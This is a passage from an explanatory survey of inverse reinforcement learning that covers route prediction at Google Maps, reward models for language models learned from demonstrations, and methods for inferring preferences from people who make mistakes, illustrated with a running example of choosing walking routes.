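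The main reduction in computation came from an algorithm called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning. A fast shortest-path search first finds the best total reward from every road to the destination. Starting from these totals, the algorithm runs the soft backward pass for only H steps. The simulated driver then chooses probabilistically for the first H stretches of road and takes the single best route from there. The algorithm is equivalent to maximum margin planning when H = 0, the Boltzmann model from Bayesian IRL when H = 1, and maximum entropy IRL when H has no limit.

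In tests with a simple reward, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing all the nearby options and using a rough idea of the rest.

A limited horizon also avoids a failure of maximum entropy on networks with loops. Suppose every junction offers two roads, each with a reward of −0.5. Each extra stretch doubles the number of paths but multiplies the weight of each path by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The total weight of paths of a given length therefore grows by 21% with each stretch, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. With rewards of −1, the total shrinks by 26% per stretch and the sum is finite. Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition and saw training go wrong when rewards came too close to zero.

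The researchers split junctions with many exits into several simpler ones and merged stretches of road that offered no choice. These changes made training a further 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on the routes. They also divided the world into regions and fitted a separate reward for each in parallel. The separate rewards also captured local habits. In Syracuse, New York, rewards learned in Barcelona were about 9% less accurate than rewards learned locally. Training the final worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

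Barnes and colleagues measured how often the best route under the learned reward matched the entire route a person took on a later date. They compared this rate with the rates for the fastest route and for the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

| Exact matches | Fastest route | With hand-tuned penalties | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
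| Cars, worldwide | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Cars, nine test areas | 40.3% | 42.7% | 50.3% |
| Mopeds and scooters, nine test areas | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |

The published improvement of "16-24%" is a relative gain over the hand-tuned version. The gain was 15.9% for cars worldwide and 24.1% for two-wheelers, which Google could test only in the nine areas. About half of all trips still differed from the predicted route at some point. The average overlap between predicted and actual routes, which gives credit for partial matches, rose from 69% to 72% for cars worldwide.

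The new planning algorithm accounts for little of this gain. It beat the next-best IRL method by about 0.2 percentage points when both used the same form of reward. The form of the reward mattered much more. In the nine areas, a weighted sum of features matched 45.5% of car trips. Adding a neural network and a separate adjustable number for every stretch of road raised this to 50.3%. Those adjustable numbers make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters.

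When the researchers looked at the largest of these numbers, they found errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so training gave it a large positive reward. In Spokane, Washington, the map showed a way through where flexible posts blocked the road, so training gave it a large penalty. Both numbers improve the directions, but they reflect errors in the map rather than drivers' preferences, because the reward was the only part of the model that training could change.

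The match rate also doesn't measure what drivers want. They had navigation switched on, so some were presumably following a route Google Maps had suggested. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect people's true preferences. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described the study as the largest published application of IRL they knew of.

### Comparisons between answers

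A language model has far more possible states than a road network, because each unfinished text is a separate state. But Sun and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *Inverse-RLignment* that the model can practise without limit and without a simulator, because an action only adds a token to the text, though it still lacks a reward.

Developers usually obtain a reward for a language model from comparisons. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and training fits a reward r under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking answer y over answer y′ is exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))). This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1, so a reward model trained on human comparisons is also a reward inferred from noisy choices. With the fitted weights for the cups, a person choosing between A and B would pick B 78% of the time, in line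 with their seven trips to B and two to A. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt again leaves these probabilities unchanged. The main difference from demonstrations, as in the routes example, is that a comparison covers only two options, while a demonstration counts as a choice over every alternative.

### Reward models from demonstrations alone

Sun and van der Schaar wanted a reward model that didn't need comparisons, which are expensive to collect and often noisy. GAIL's method would train a discriminator to tell demonstrated answers from the model's own, and use its output as the reward. This can fail because the demonstrations usually come from a different writer, either a person or a stronger model. The discriminator can then tell the answers apart by favourite verbs or layout habits, and a model trained on that reward learns those habits instead of the qualities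 that made the answers good.

Their solution starts with supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The discriminator then learns to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from those of the same model before fine-tuning. The two sets of answers share most of their quirks, so the differences between them are more likely to come from the demonstrations. The resulting reward in effect favours the changes fine-tuning made to the model, and it can be used to push the model further in the same direction.

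They tested this on two sets of prompts, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, with demonstrations written by GPT-4. The fine-tuned model wrote many answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. GPT-4 then compared that answer with one picked by a reward model trained on preferences, and with a plain answer from the fine-tuned model.

| Reward from demonstrations against | Won | Tied | Lost |
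|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, harmlessness | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuned model, helpfulness | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Reward from comparisons, harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Reward from comparisons, helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

Demonstrations were about as useful as comparisons here. However, GPT-4 both provided the demonstrations and judged the results, which may have favoured the reward built from its own answers. The models were also small, with at most 2 billion parameters. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also learns a reward model directly from demonstrations, for use when no comparisons exist.

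*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to refusing harmful requests. Its method, DR-IRL, looks for the reward whose best policy would make the demonstrations most probable, with a penalty on policies that stray far from the original model. Each update raises the reward of the demonstrated answer relative to the current model's answer to the same prompt. This is the maximum entropy rule of observed minus expected totals, with a neural network in place of the features.

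They fitted a separate reward model for each of seven kinds of harm, such as insults and invasions of privacy, using 1,000 harmful requests for each. They then trained the model on these rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning, but multiplied the learning signal for each prompt by a weight. The weight depends on how much the model's answer differs from the demonstration and on how clearly the reward model separates the two.

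The table shows scores on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests in disguise, where 1 is best.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.405 | 0.381 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.470 | 0.495 |
| Reinforcement learning, conventional reward | 0.811 | 0.516 |
| Reinforcement learning, inferred rewards | 0.892 | 0.596 |
| The same with weighted prompts | 0.936 | 0.880 |

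The inferred rewards added about 0.08 for each model. For Qwen, the weighting added 0.28, so most of the improvement over conventional reinforcement learning came from the weighting rather than from IRL. The full method did not make the models less useful. It raised Llama's score on school mathematics problems from 85.6% to 88.1%, whereas supervised fine-tuning had lowered it to 72.0%.

The researchers fitted these rewards to demonstrations that the language model generated from a template ending in a refusal, not to human behaviour. The method therefore recovered the goal that the researchers had put into the template.

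### Rewards that people can read

When a neural network scores answers, people can't see which qualities it is scoring. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restricted the discriminator to eight named features of an answer: its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, their squares and their products, so a person can look up what each one contributes. Although the title refers to imitating humans, the demonstrations again came from a language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers for adults and for children.

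After fine-tuning on these answers and then training on the inferred reward, a small model with 3 billion parameters beat the original model in 85.8% of decided comparisons. Fine-tuning alone reached 79.0%, and training the fine-tuned model to maximise the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly lowered this to 73.8%. The demonstrations evidently contained information about how helpful and how harmless an answer should be. For a model from another family, however, maximising the scores directly worked better than training on the inferred reward, with 75.9% against 61.8%.

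The readable weights also exposed a failure that occurred when the researchers fitted the reward once and then froze it. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate was only 58.1%. The weights on length were positive, so longer answers tended to earn more reward, even far beyond the demonstrations' average of 532 tokens. By the end, the discriminator rated the model's answers as more typical of the demonstrator than the demonstrator's own. Refitting the reward during training kept answers at around 650 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate. The frozen reward did almost as well, at 83.7%, when length was left out of the features.

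A reward that works only while someone keeps refitting it shares some of GAIL's weakness. It can help train one model, but it does not describe the demonstrator's goal well enough for another machine to pursue safely on its own.

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, went further and had a language model write the reward as a short Python program. The search for a good program works like breeding:

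1. The language model reads some demonstrations and writes a first set of reward programs.
2. The system rates each program by how well it gives high scores to the demonstrator's states and low scores to states from other behaviour, using AIRL's training objective.
3. It picks programs, favouring the better ones, and shows the language model their code along with states that they scored wrongly. The language model writes improved versions, and the system keeps the best.
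4. If necessary, a learner trains on the best program, and its behaviour supplies new examples of what the reward should score low.

The researchers gave the language model no description of the task. On BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as opening a door of a certain colour, GRACE used 8 demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. The table shows the success rates of learners trained on each method's reward and on the true reward.

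| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |

The comparison favours GRACE somewhat. Its programs read a grid of codes for object types and colours, while GAIL's discriminator had to work from images. GRACE could also use what its language model had learned about doors, keys and the kinds of goals people set. Like the prior in Bayesian IRL, that knowledge makes some of the many rewards that fit the behaviour more likely to be selected. For a person carrying cups, GRACE would probably generate a reward that penalises wet floors, but it might never generate one that favours the view along route B.

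GRACE loses this advantage when the state contains more numbers. On a simulated humanoid body, learners trained on its rewards scored 5,809 or 5,921, depending on the language model, compared with about 6,500 for GAIL and AIRL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models reason poorly about long lists of numbers, and they consider neural networks better suited to raw images.

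When a correct reward proved hard to learn from, the researchers asked the language model to reshape it so that the score rose steadily along each demonstration. This made learning much faster on the task with two doors. But the finished program can then contain hints about how to reach the goal as well as the goal itself, and although the code is readable, a reader may mistake a hint for something the demonstrator wanted. In BabyAI, the demonstrator was a program that solves every level optimally, so the language model never had to distinguish detours that reflected a preference from those that were mistakes.

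## Learning from people who make mistakes

Most people are less reliable demonstrators than a program that solves every level. They sometimes take a wrong turning at random, and a learning algorithm can allow for this by treating every choice as slightly unpredictable. Someone who keeps overlooking the same thing has a systematic bias that pushes their choices in one direction, so the algorithm needs a model of that particular bias. People also need weeks to learn their way around a new building. Their choices improve over that time, so their early trips are weaker evidence of what they want than their later ones.

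### What beta absorbs

The usual allowance for slips is the number β in the Boltzmann model, which Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call the rationality constant. The learner rarely knows β, but for a single decision this matters less than it might seem. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give a formula for the reward that reproduces any set of choice rates p(a) exactly:

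R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p) + constant

The average runs over all the actions. A wrong β therefore only rescales the reward, as it does for the ten cup trips:

| Assumed β | Weight per minute | Weight per wet patch | Minutes a patch is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.95 | −4.45 | 2.3 |
| 1 | −0.97 | −2.23 | 2.3 |
| 2 | −0.49 | −1.11 | 2.3 |

This is harmless unless something else has already fixed the scale. Suppose the designer sets the weight per minute to −1 and assumes that β is 3, although the trips fit a β of about 1. A person that reliable would hardly ever take A by accident, so the learner fits the two trips along A by lowering its estimate of how bad the wet patch is to 1.5 minutes. Pooling different people causes a milder distortion. If a careful person (β = 2) and a careless one (β = 0.5) both consider a wet patch as bad as 2.3 extra minutes, fitting one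 β to equal numbers of their trips gives an estimate of 2.5 minutes.

No value of β can represent a bias that makes a worse route more popular than a better one. Suppose someone would walk 4.3 extra minutes to avoid a wet patch. For them, A, which crosses the patch, is as bad as a dry route of 6.3 minutes, while C takes only 5. The Boltzmann model therefore never predicts more trips along A than along C. But if this person often fails to notice the patch, they may well take A twice as often as C.

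### Refitting the ten trips

Suppose the person overlooks the patch one time in four, and on those trips chooses as if A were dry. The rate for each route is then a mixture:

P(route) = ¾ × P(route, patch seen) + ¼ × P(route, patch overlooked)

With β = 1, we can solve for the weights in four steps.

1. B and C are both dry, so overlooking the patch doesn't affect the choice between them. The person still takes B seven times as often as C to save two minutes, which puts the weight per minute at −0.973, as before.
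2. When the person overlooks the patch, A looks like the best route. With this weight, they take A on 70% of such trips, B on 26% and C on 4%.
3. A quarter of 70% is 17.5%, so oversights account for 17.5 of the 20 percentage points that belong to A. The other 2.5 points come from the three quarters of trips on which the person saw the patch. On those trips, they take A only 3.4% of the time.
4. Let p be the penalty for a patch. The Boltzmann formula gives exp(−p) / (exp(−p) + 0.432) = 0.034, where 0.432 is the combined weight of B and C relative to a dry A. The solution is p = 4.19, and dividing by 0.973 gives about 4.3 minutes.

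The same ten trips now give an estimate of 4.3 minutes for a patch, instead of 2.3. Both models reproduce the rates of 20%, 70% and 10% exactly, so more trips at these rates would not show which is right. But if someone locks route B, the machine has to choose between A and C. With the first estimate, A counts as 4.3 minutes and C as 5, so the machine takes A. With the second, A counts as 6.3 minutes, so it takes C.

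The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed rate of oversights. It is 2.7 minutes if the person overlooks the patch 10% of the time and 3.4 minutes if they overlook it 20% of the time. At about 29%, oversights explain every trip along A, so the person's dislike of wet floors could be arbitrarily strong. The learner therefore needs separate evidence about the rate, which it could get by asking the person after some trips whether they noticed the patch. Researchers have proved that a learner cannot, in general, separate goals from errors using behaviour alone, as the next section explains.

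### Temptation and false beliefs

A person who smokes every day while wishing to quit is making a systematic mistake. A learner that treats all mistakes as random noise will conclude that this person wants to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that also allows for people abandoning their own plans or having false beliefs.

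They modelled abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose that k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it. At the start, the doughnut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal for 10/6, or about 1.7, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal for only 10/3, or about 3.3, so the person goes in. The ordinary discount factor γ can't produce this change of mind, because it always multiplies the meal by an extra γ² compared with the doughnut, however far away both are.

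A "naive" planner does not foresee the change of mind and walks past the doughnut shop, where it is tempted, whereas a "sophisticated" planner with the same preferences may take a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. The learner watches someone walk around a small map and uses Bayesian inference to estimate how probable each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and planner type is. If the person heads for the café but ends up with a doughnut, the learner infers either that their choices are very noisy or that they plan naively. If they plan naively, they must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist.

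The person's behaviour may also reflect a false belief. Suppose they take the long route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. They may be avoiding the doughnuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

Evans and his co-authors compared the learner's conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people were told that the walker knew the map, and saw two earlier trips suggesting a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the next trip. Other participants, who did not have this background, favoured false beliefs or a simple preference for one shop over another, as the learner did.

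In the last experiment, the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. A version without inconsistent planning inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. These results modestly support the model with inconsistent planning. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split, and agreement between the model and people doesn't show that either was right.

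### When a bias reveals more

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's reward, so they need simulated people to test whether a learner infers preferences correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of departure from optimal planning by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time.

| Part of the equation | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Takes better actions more often but not always (Boltzmann) |
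| Transition probabilities | Misjudges how predictable outcomes are (illusion of control), or expects good or bad outcomes too often (optimism or pessimism) |
| Reward | Barely distinguishes large amounts, and weighs losses differently from gains (prospect bias) |
| Sum of rewards over time | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Undervalues or ignores later rewards (two kinds of short-sightedness, and hyperbolic discounting) |

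The simulated people acted in 20 random tasks, each with 10 states and 2 actions. The learner knew exactly how each person planned and had to work out which of 64 possible rewards the person had. Many biases made this harder, especially in extreme forms. But with 30 recorded steps, the learner did better with some biased people than with a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least one strength of every kind of bias except prospect bias, and the most informative person was an optimist.

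A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about their goals than a rational person, who often behaves the same way under many different rewards. One test used a grid of slippery ice with holes and two prizes. A rational walker always detoured around a hole to reach the larger prize, whatever the smaller, nearer one was worth. A short-sighted walker headed for the smaller prize if it was worth anything, so its path revealed whether that prize had any value.

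In a driving simulation, the learner had four candidate rewards that differed in how much the driver wanted to go fast. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four. The learner's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the true reward, was 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 it would get by giving all four equal probability. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. With these drivers, the loss fell to 0.690, about as low as if the learner had narrowed the four candidates to two.

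Chan and colleagues also proved that in some tasks a learner can infer nothing about the reward from a rational person's choices, but can identify it exactly from the choice rates of a Boltzmann-rational person if it knows β. The occasional trips along A and C are informative for the same reason.

These gains disappear when the learner has the wrong model of the person. When it treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its conclusions were sometimes less accurate than the prior it held before seeing any behaviour. In the ice example, the short-sighted walker had not looked far enough ahead to consider the farther prize, but the learner took the walker's choice to mean that the nearer prize was worth nearly as much.

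A rough model of the bias often helped. In many tests, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength beat one that assumed Boltzmann choice. A learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other also did better than one that ignored short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but leave it to future studies to test whether people can do this usefully.

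### Foresight that changes with the situation

How many steps ahead people plan depends on their situation. They may look further ahead on an empty road than in front of an oncoming car. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds this varying foresight to AIRL, the adversarial method that returns a reward. The Google Maps system also used a limited planning horizon, but it was the same everywhere.

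Their method trains several policies with a single shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. After training, the method freezes these policies and fits another network, called a router, to the recordings. In each state, the router assigns a weight to every policy, and a high weight on a long-range policy suggests that the person was planning far ahead at that moment.

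The researchers used recordings of 52 people in a simulated street-crossing task and 47 people in a simulated motorway task. They measured how often each method's most likely action matched the person's action in episodes held back from training.

| Method | Crossing the street | Overtaking on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Horizon fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
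| Horizon that varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying the horizon clearly helped, although on the street-crossing task a single limited horizon achieved most of the improvement over standard AIRL. Behaviour cloning still predicted actions best, as one might expect, since it is trained only to do that.

A method can predict behaviour better without inferring a reward that is closer to the truth. The new method's rewards correlated with those of standard AIRL at about 0.75 on average in the street task and 0.86 in the motorway task. Rewards from repeated runs of the new method correlated with each other only slightly more, at about 0.80 and 0.87. So modelling foresight changed the predicted behaviour a good deal but the inferred preferences much less.

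It is also uncertain whether the router measures foresight. In the street-crossing task, people whose estimated foresight varied more tended to be less anxious, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for task performance. On the motorway, the estimated change in foresight near another car differed considerably between training runs. Kim, Jeong and their co-authors suggest checking the measure by putting people under time pressure, which should shorten their foresight.

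### People who are still learning

All the models so far assume that a person's habits stay the same while the learner observes them. But someone who has just joined a film-streaming service may try many genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and their early choices reveal little about their taste. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what a learner can conclude from such a person's choices if it cannot observe how much they enjoyed each one.

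How well a learner can do by watching someone who makes mistakes depends on how that person improves. One assumption is that the person has "no regret", meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The learner can then find good actions by assuming that the best action is the one the person took last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guaranteed upper limit on the learner's total loss is only 1 higher than the limit on the person's.

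But under this assumption, no method can reliably recover the whole reward. Someone who takes route B every day has no regret whether B is the only good route or all three are equally good, so the learner's error may not shrink no matter how long it watches.

The second, stronger assumption is that the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimate of the reward, and that this estimate approaches the truth over time. The learner can then count how often the person has taken each action since the beginning and put these rates into the formula given earlier. If the person's total estimation error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the learner's average error also shrinks towards zero, apart from an unimportant constant. The guarantee requires the learner to know β and the person to try every action at least once. It is also weak when the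 person takes some action very rarely.

Suppose a newcomer to the building takes A twice, B three times and C five times in their first ten trips, then settles into the usual rates of 20%, 70% and 10%. From the first ten trips, the learner would infer that the person likes walking further. After 100 trips, it would equate a wet patch with about 2.5 minutes of walking, and after 1,000 trips with 2.3, because the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record.

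A learner can fit a new reward for each period instead of averaging over the changes. Pan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, did this month by month for taxi drivers in Shenzhen, China. They described each place and time by ten features, four about the driver personally, such as the distance from home, and six about the work, such as the usual number of pickups. They then compared 200 drivers whose hourly earnings had risen most between July and December 2016 with 200 whose earnings had barely changed.

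The steady drivers' weights did not change significantly. The improving drivers' weights on the number of pickups, trip duration and traffic changed significantly over gaps of more than three months. Their weights on the personal features stayed the same. One driver, whose earnings rose from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan an hour, had begun to look for morning passengers in the busiest areas.

Pan and colleagues describe these changes as shifts in preference, but also say that the drivers were learning where to find good fares. A driver who wanted money in July probably still wanted it in December, but had learned that busy areas were a better place to earn it. A reward built from features such as pickups mixes the driver's goal with their knowledge of how to reach it. When the weights change, the fit alone doesn't show whether the driver now wants something different or has become better at the job.

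### When nobody demonstrates the best behaviour

A learner may have recordings of several people and a rough idea of how good each one is, but no reliable model of their mistakes. It can then use an upper bound on how much reward each person loses by not acting optimally. A racing team, for example, employs professionals, test drivers and beginners, and knows roughly how far apart they are in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies what weaker demonstrators add when the learner can also watch an optimal one.

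In their simplest example, the best driver takes one action and a weaker driver takes another, losing at most ξ in reward. The best driver's behaviour shows that the first action's reward is at least as high as the second's, and the weaker driver's behaviour shows that the difference is at most ξ.

The same reasoning helps with the cups. An optimal person who always takes B shows only that a wet patch is as bad as at least one extra minute, and it could be as bad as a hundred. Suppose a colleague always takes A, and we know that this is at most 2 minutes worse for them than the best choice. Since B takes 3 minutes, A can be no worse for the colleague than 5 minutes. If both people have the same preferences, a patch must be as bad as between 1 and 3 extra minutes. A colleague who also always took B would have added no information. A weaker demonstrator is therefore most useful when they behave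 differently from the best one but do almost as well.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, showed that the learner may not need an optimal demonstrator. For each person, their method finds the rewards under which that person's behaviour falls short of optimal by no more than a given bound. It then keeps only the rewards that pass this test for everyone.

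| Demonstrator | Known bound on shortfall | What it implies about a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | 1.5 minutes | Worth at most 2.5 minutes |
| Always takes C | 2 minutes | Worth at least 1 minute |

The person who takes A loses at most 1.5 minutes compared with B, so A counts as at most 4.5 minutes. The person who takes C loses 2 minutes compared with B. If a patch were worth less than 1 minute, A would be better than B, and this person would be losing more than 2 minutes. A patch is therefore worth between 1 and 2.5 minutes. B is the best route throughout that range, although neither person took it.

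Kim, Deshmukh and their co-authors proved that this can work in general if the demonstrators' weaknesses are varied enough and the bounds are tight. Adding a demonstrator with a correct bound never enlarges the set of possible rewards. A reward that is the same everywhere still satisfies every bound, so the method must also choose among the remaining rewards. It picks one under which the demonstrators beat a deliberately poor policy by the widest margin.

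They compared the method with maximum entropy IRL on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. Maximum entropy gives a high reward to whatever people do often, and few demonstrators took any given shortcut.

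They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and the others incorrectly. After learning from all five, the reward model preferred a correct solution to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The average across one to five demonstrators was 70%, compared with 32% for maximum entropy, which did worse than guessing.

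Someone has to supply the bounds, and mistakes in them can change what we infer. If we set the bound for the person who takes C at 2.5 minutes, a patch might be worth only half a minute, and A could be the best route. If we set it at 1.5 minutes, no reward fits, because C is always at least 2 minutes worse than B. When the bounds are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results, but they acknowledge this is a rule of thumb.

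### When the recording is at fault

A person can also seem to make mistakes because the recording is wrong or incomplete. Object-recognition software can misidentify objects in the video, and other people can block the camera's view. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* lists sensor noise and blocked views as common problems in robotics. Since the person may have acted correctly, the remedy is to estimate what they did, rather than change the model of how they make choices.

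To correct for misreadings, the learner needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each recording for every true action. Suppose the camera software labels one in ten trips along B as A. Seven of the ten recorded trips are labelled B, so the true rate for B is 0.7/0.9, or 78%, and the true rate for A is only 12%. A wet patch is then worth about 2.8 minutes instead of 2.3. The arithmetic resembles the correction for a person who overlooks the patch, but this error rate is much easier to measure, because an engineer can walk each route a hundred times and count the wrong labels.

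When part of a trip is hidden, the learner can add up the probabilities of every trip that fits what it observed. If the camera was blocked but the person arrived with dry shoes, they took B or C, so the probability of this observation is the probability of B plus the probability of C. If the learner has no evidence about the route, the sum covers all three routes and equals 1 whatever the reward is, so the trip doesn't affect the estimate. Dropping hidden steps instead can mislead the learner if, for example, the camera fails more often in the corridor on route A.

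An older method fills the gaps in rounds, using a general technique called expectation-maximisation. In each round, as *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) describes it, the learner uses its current reward to estimate the probability of each way of filling the gaps. It then averages the feature totals over all of them and fits a new reward to these averages. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, instead included the sum over hidden steps in Bayesian IRL, together with an observation model, and looked for the most probable reward.

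Suresh and Doshi tested their method and expectation-maximisation on a robot arm that learned to sort onions by watching a person. The person inspected each onion, then put blemished ones in a bin and good ones back on the conveyor. The robot had 12 recordings, with about four hidden steps in each, and its vision software was wrong roughly 30% of the time. It then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy. With Suresh and Doshi's method, the robot put 25 onions in the bin, of which 23 were blemished, and missed 7 blemished ones. With expectation-maximisation, extended to use the same observation model, it put 26 in the bin, of which 16 were blemished, and missed 9. Suresh and Doshi's method also learned more than ten times as fast.

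Both methods assume we know which steps are missing. It is harder to notice that a whole kind of information is missing, such as how late the person was for a meeting. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors always choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the data leave out blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, even though every decision was correct.

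Their method cannot recover the missing information, but it estimates how much there would have to be. It first fits an ordinary reward to all the recordings and freezes it. Then, for each recording separately, it looks for the smallest adjustments to that reward that would make the person's actions look nearly optimal. Under the original fit for the cups, A counts as 4.3 minutes, B as 3 and C as 5. To make every trip at least tie for best, we would have to improve A by 1.3 minutes on two trips and C by 2 minutes on one, or 4.6 minutes in total.

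In tests on simulated navigation tasks, the adjustments grew as Benac and colleagues hid more relevant information, and hiding unimportant features had little effect. They also applied the method to a cancer treatment simulator and to intensive care records. A large total is a reason to collect better data, or at least to treat the inferred reward with caution. But the method assumes that the people were experts who chose well, so three careless trips would produce the same 4.6 minutes as three trips with good reasons that nobody recorded.

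## What happens when the model of human error is wrong

To tell a careless trip from one with a good reason, a learner needs to know both what the person wants and how they make choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal both, however much of it the learner observes.

### One behaviour, many pairs of goal and planner

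Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of two things. One is the reward R. The other is the planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward fit the person's policy π if

p(R) = π

The learner observes only π. The proof assumes that it already knows π perfectly, so more observation has nothing to add.

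Suppose the person always takes route B. At least three very different pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward per minute | Reward per wet patch | Scores of A, B and C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route | −1 | −2 | −4, −3, −5 | B |
| Takes the worst route | +1 | +2 | 4, 3, 5 | B |
| Takes B whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |

The first person wants to avoid wet floors and chooses well. The second wants long walks and wet floors but always picks the route with the least of both. The third has no preference and takes B out of habit. A machine should take B to serve the first person and C to serve the second, and it can take any route for the third.

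Watching a person in a changed building can narrow down the possible rewards when we know the person is rational, but it doesn't help here. If someone locks route B, the first person takes A because −4 is better than −5. The second also takes A, because they want the worst-scoring route and 4 is less than 5. The third acts from habit, which can include any rule for locked doors, such as taking A when B is locked.

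The general theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, whatever policy a machine follows without knowing the planner, there is a reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

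Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can run one on the other to get the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
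2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a useless pair. One is the habit planner with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes two minus signs. So the true pair and its opposite have nearly the same complexity.
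4. The true pair is probably much more complex than the useless ones, because it also has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these simple operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would need many such details. People also disagree about which choices are errors, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

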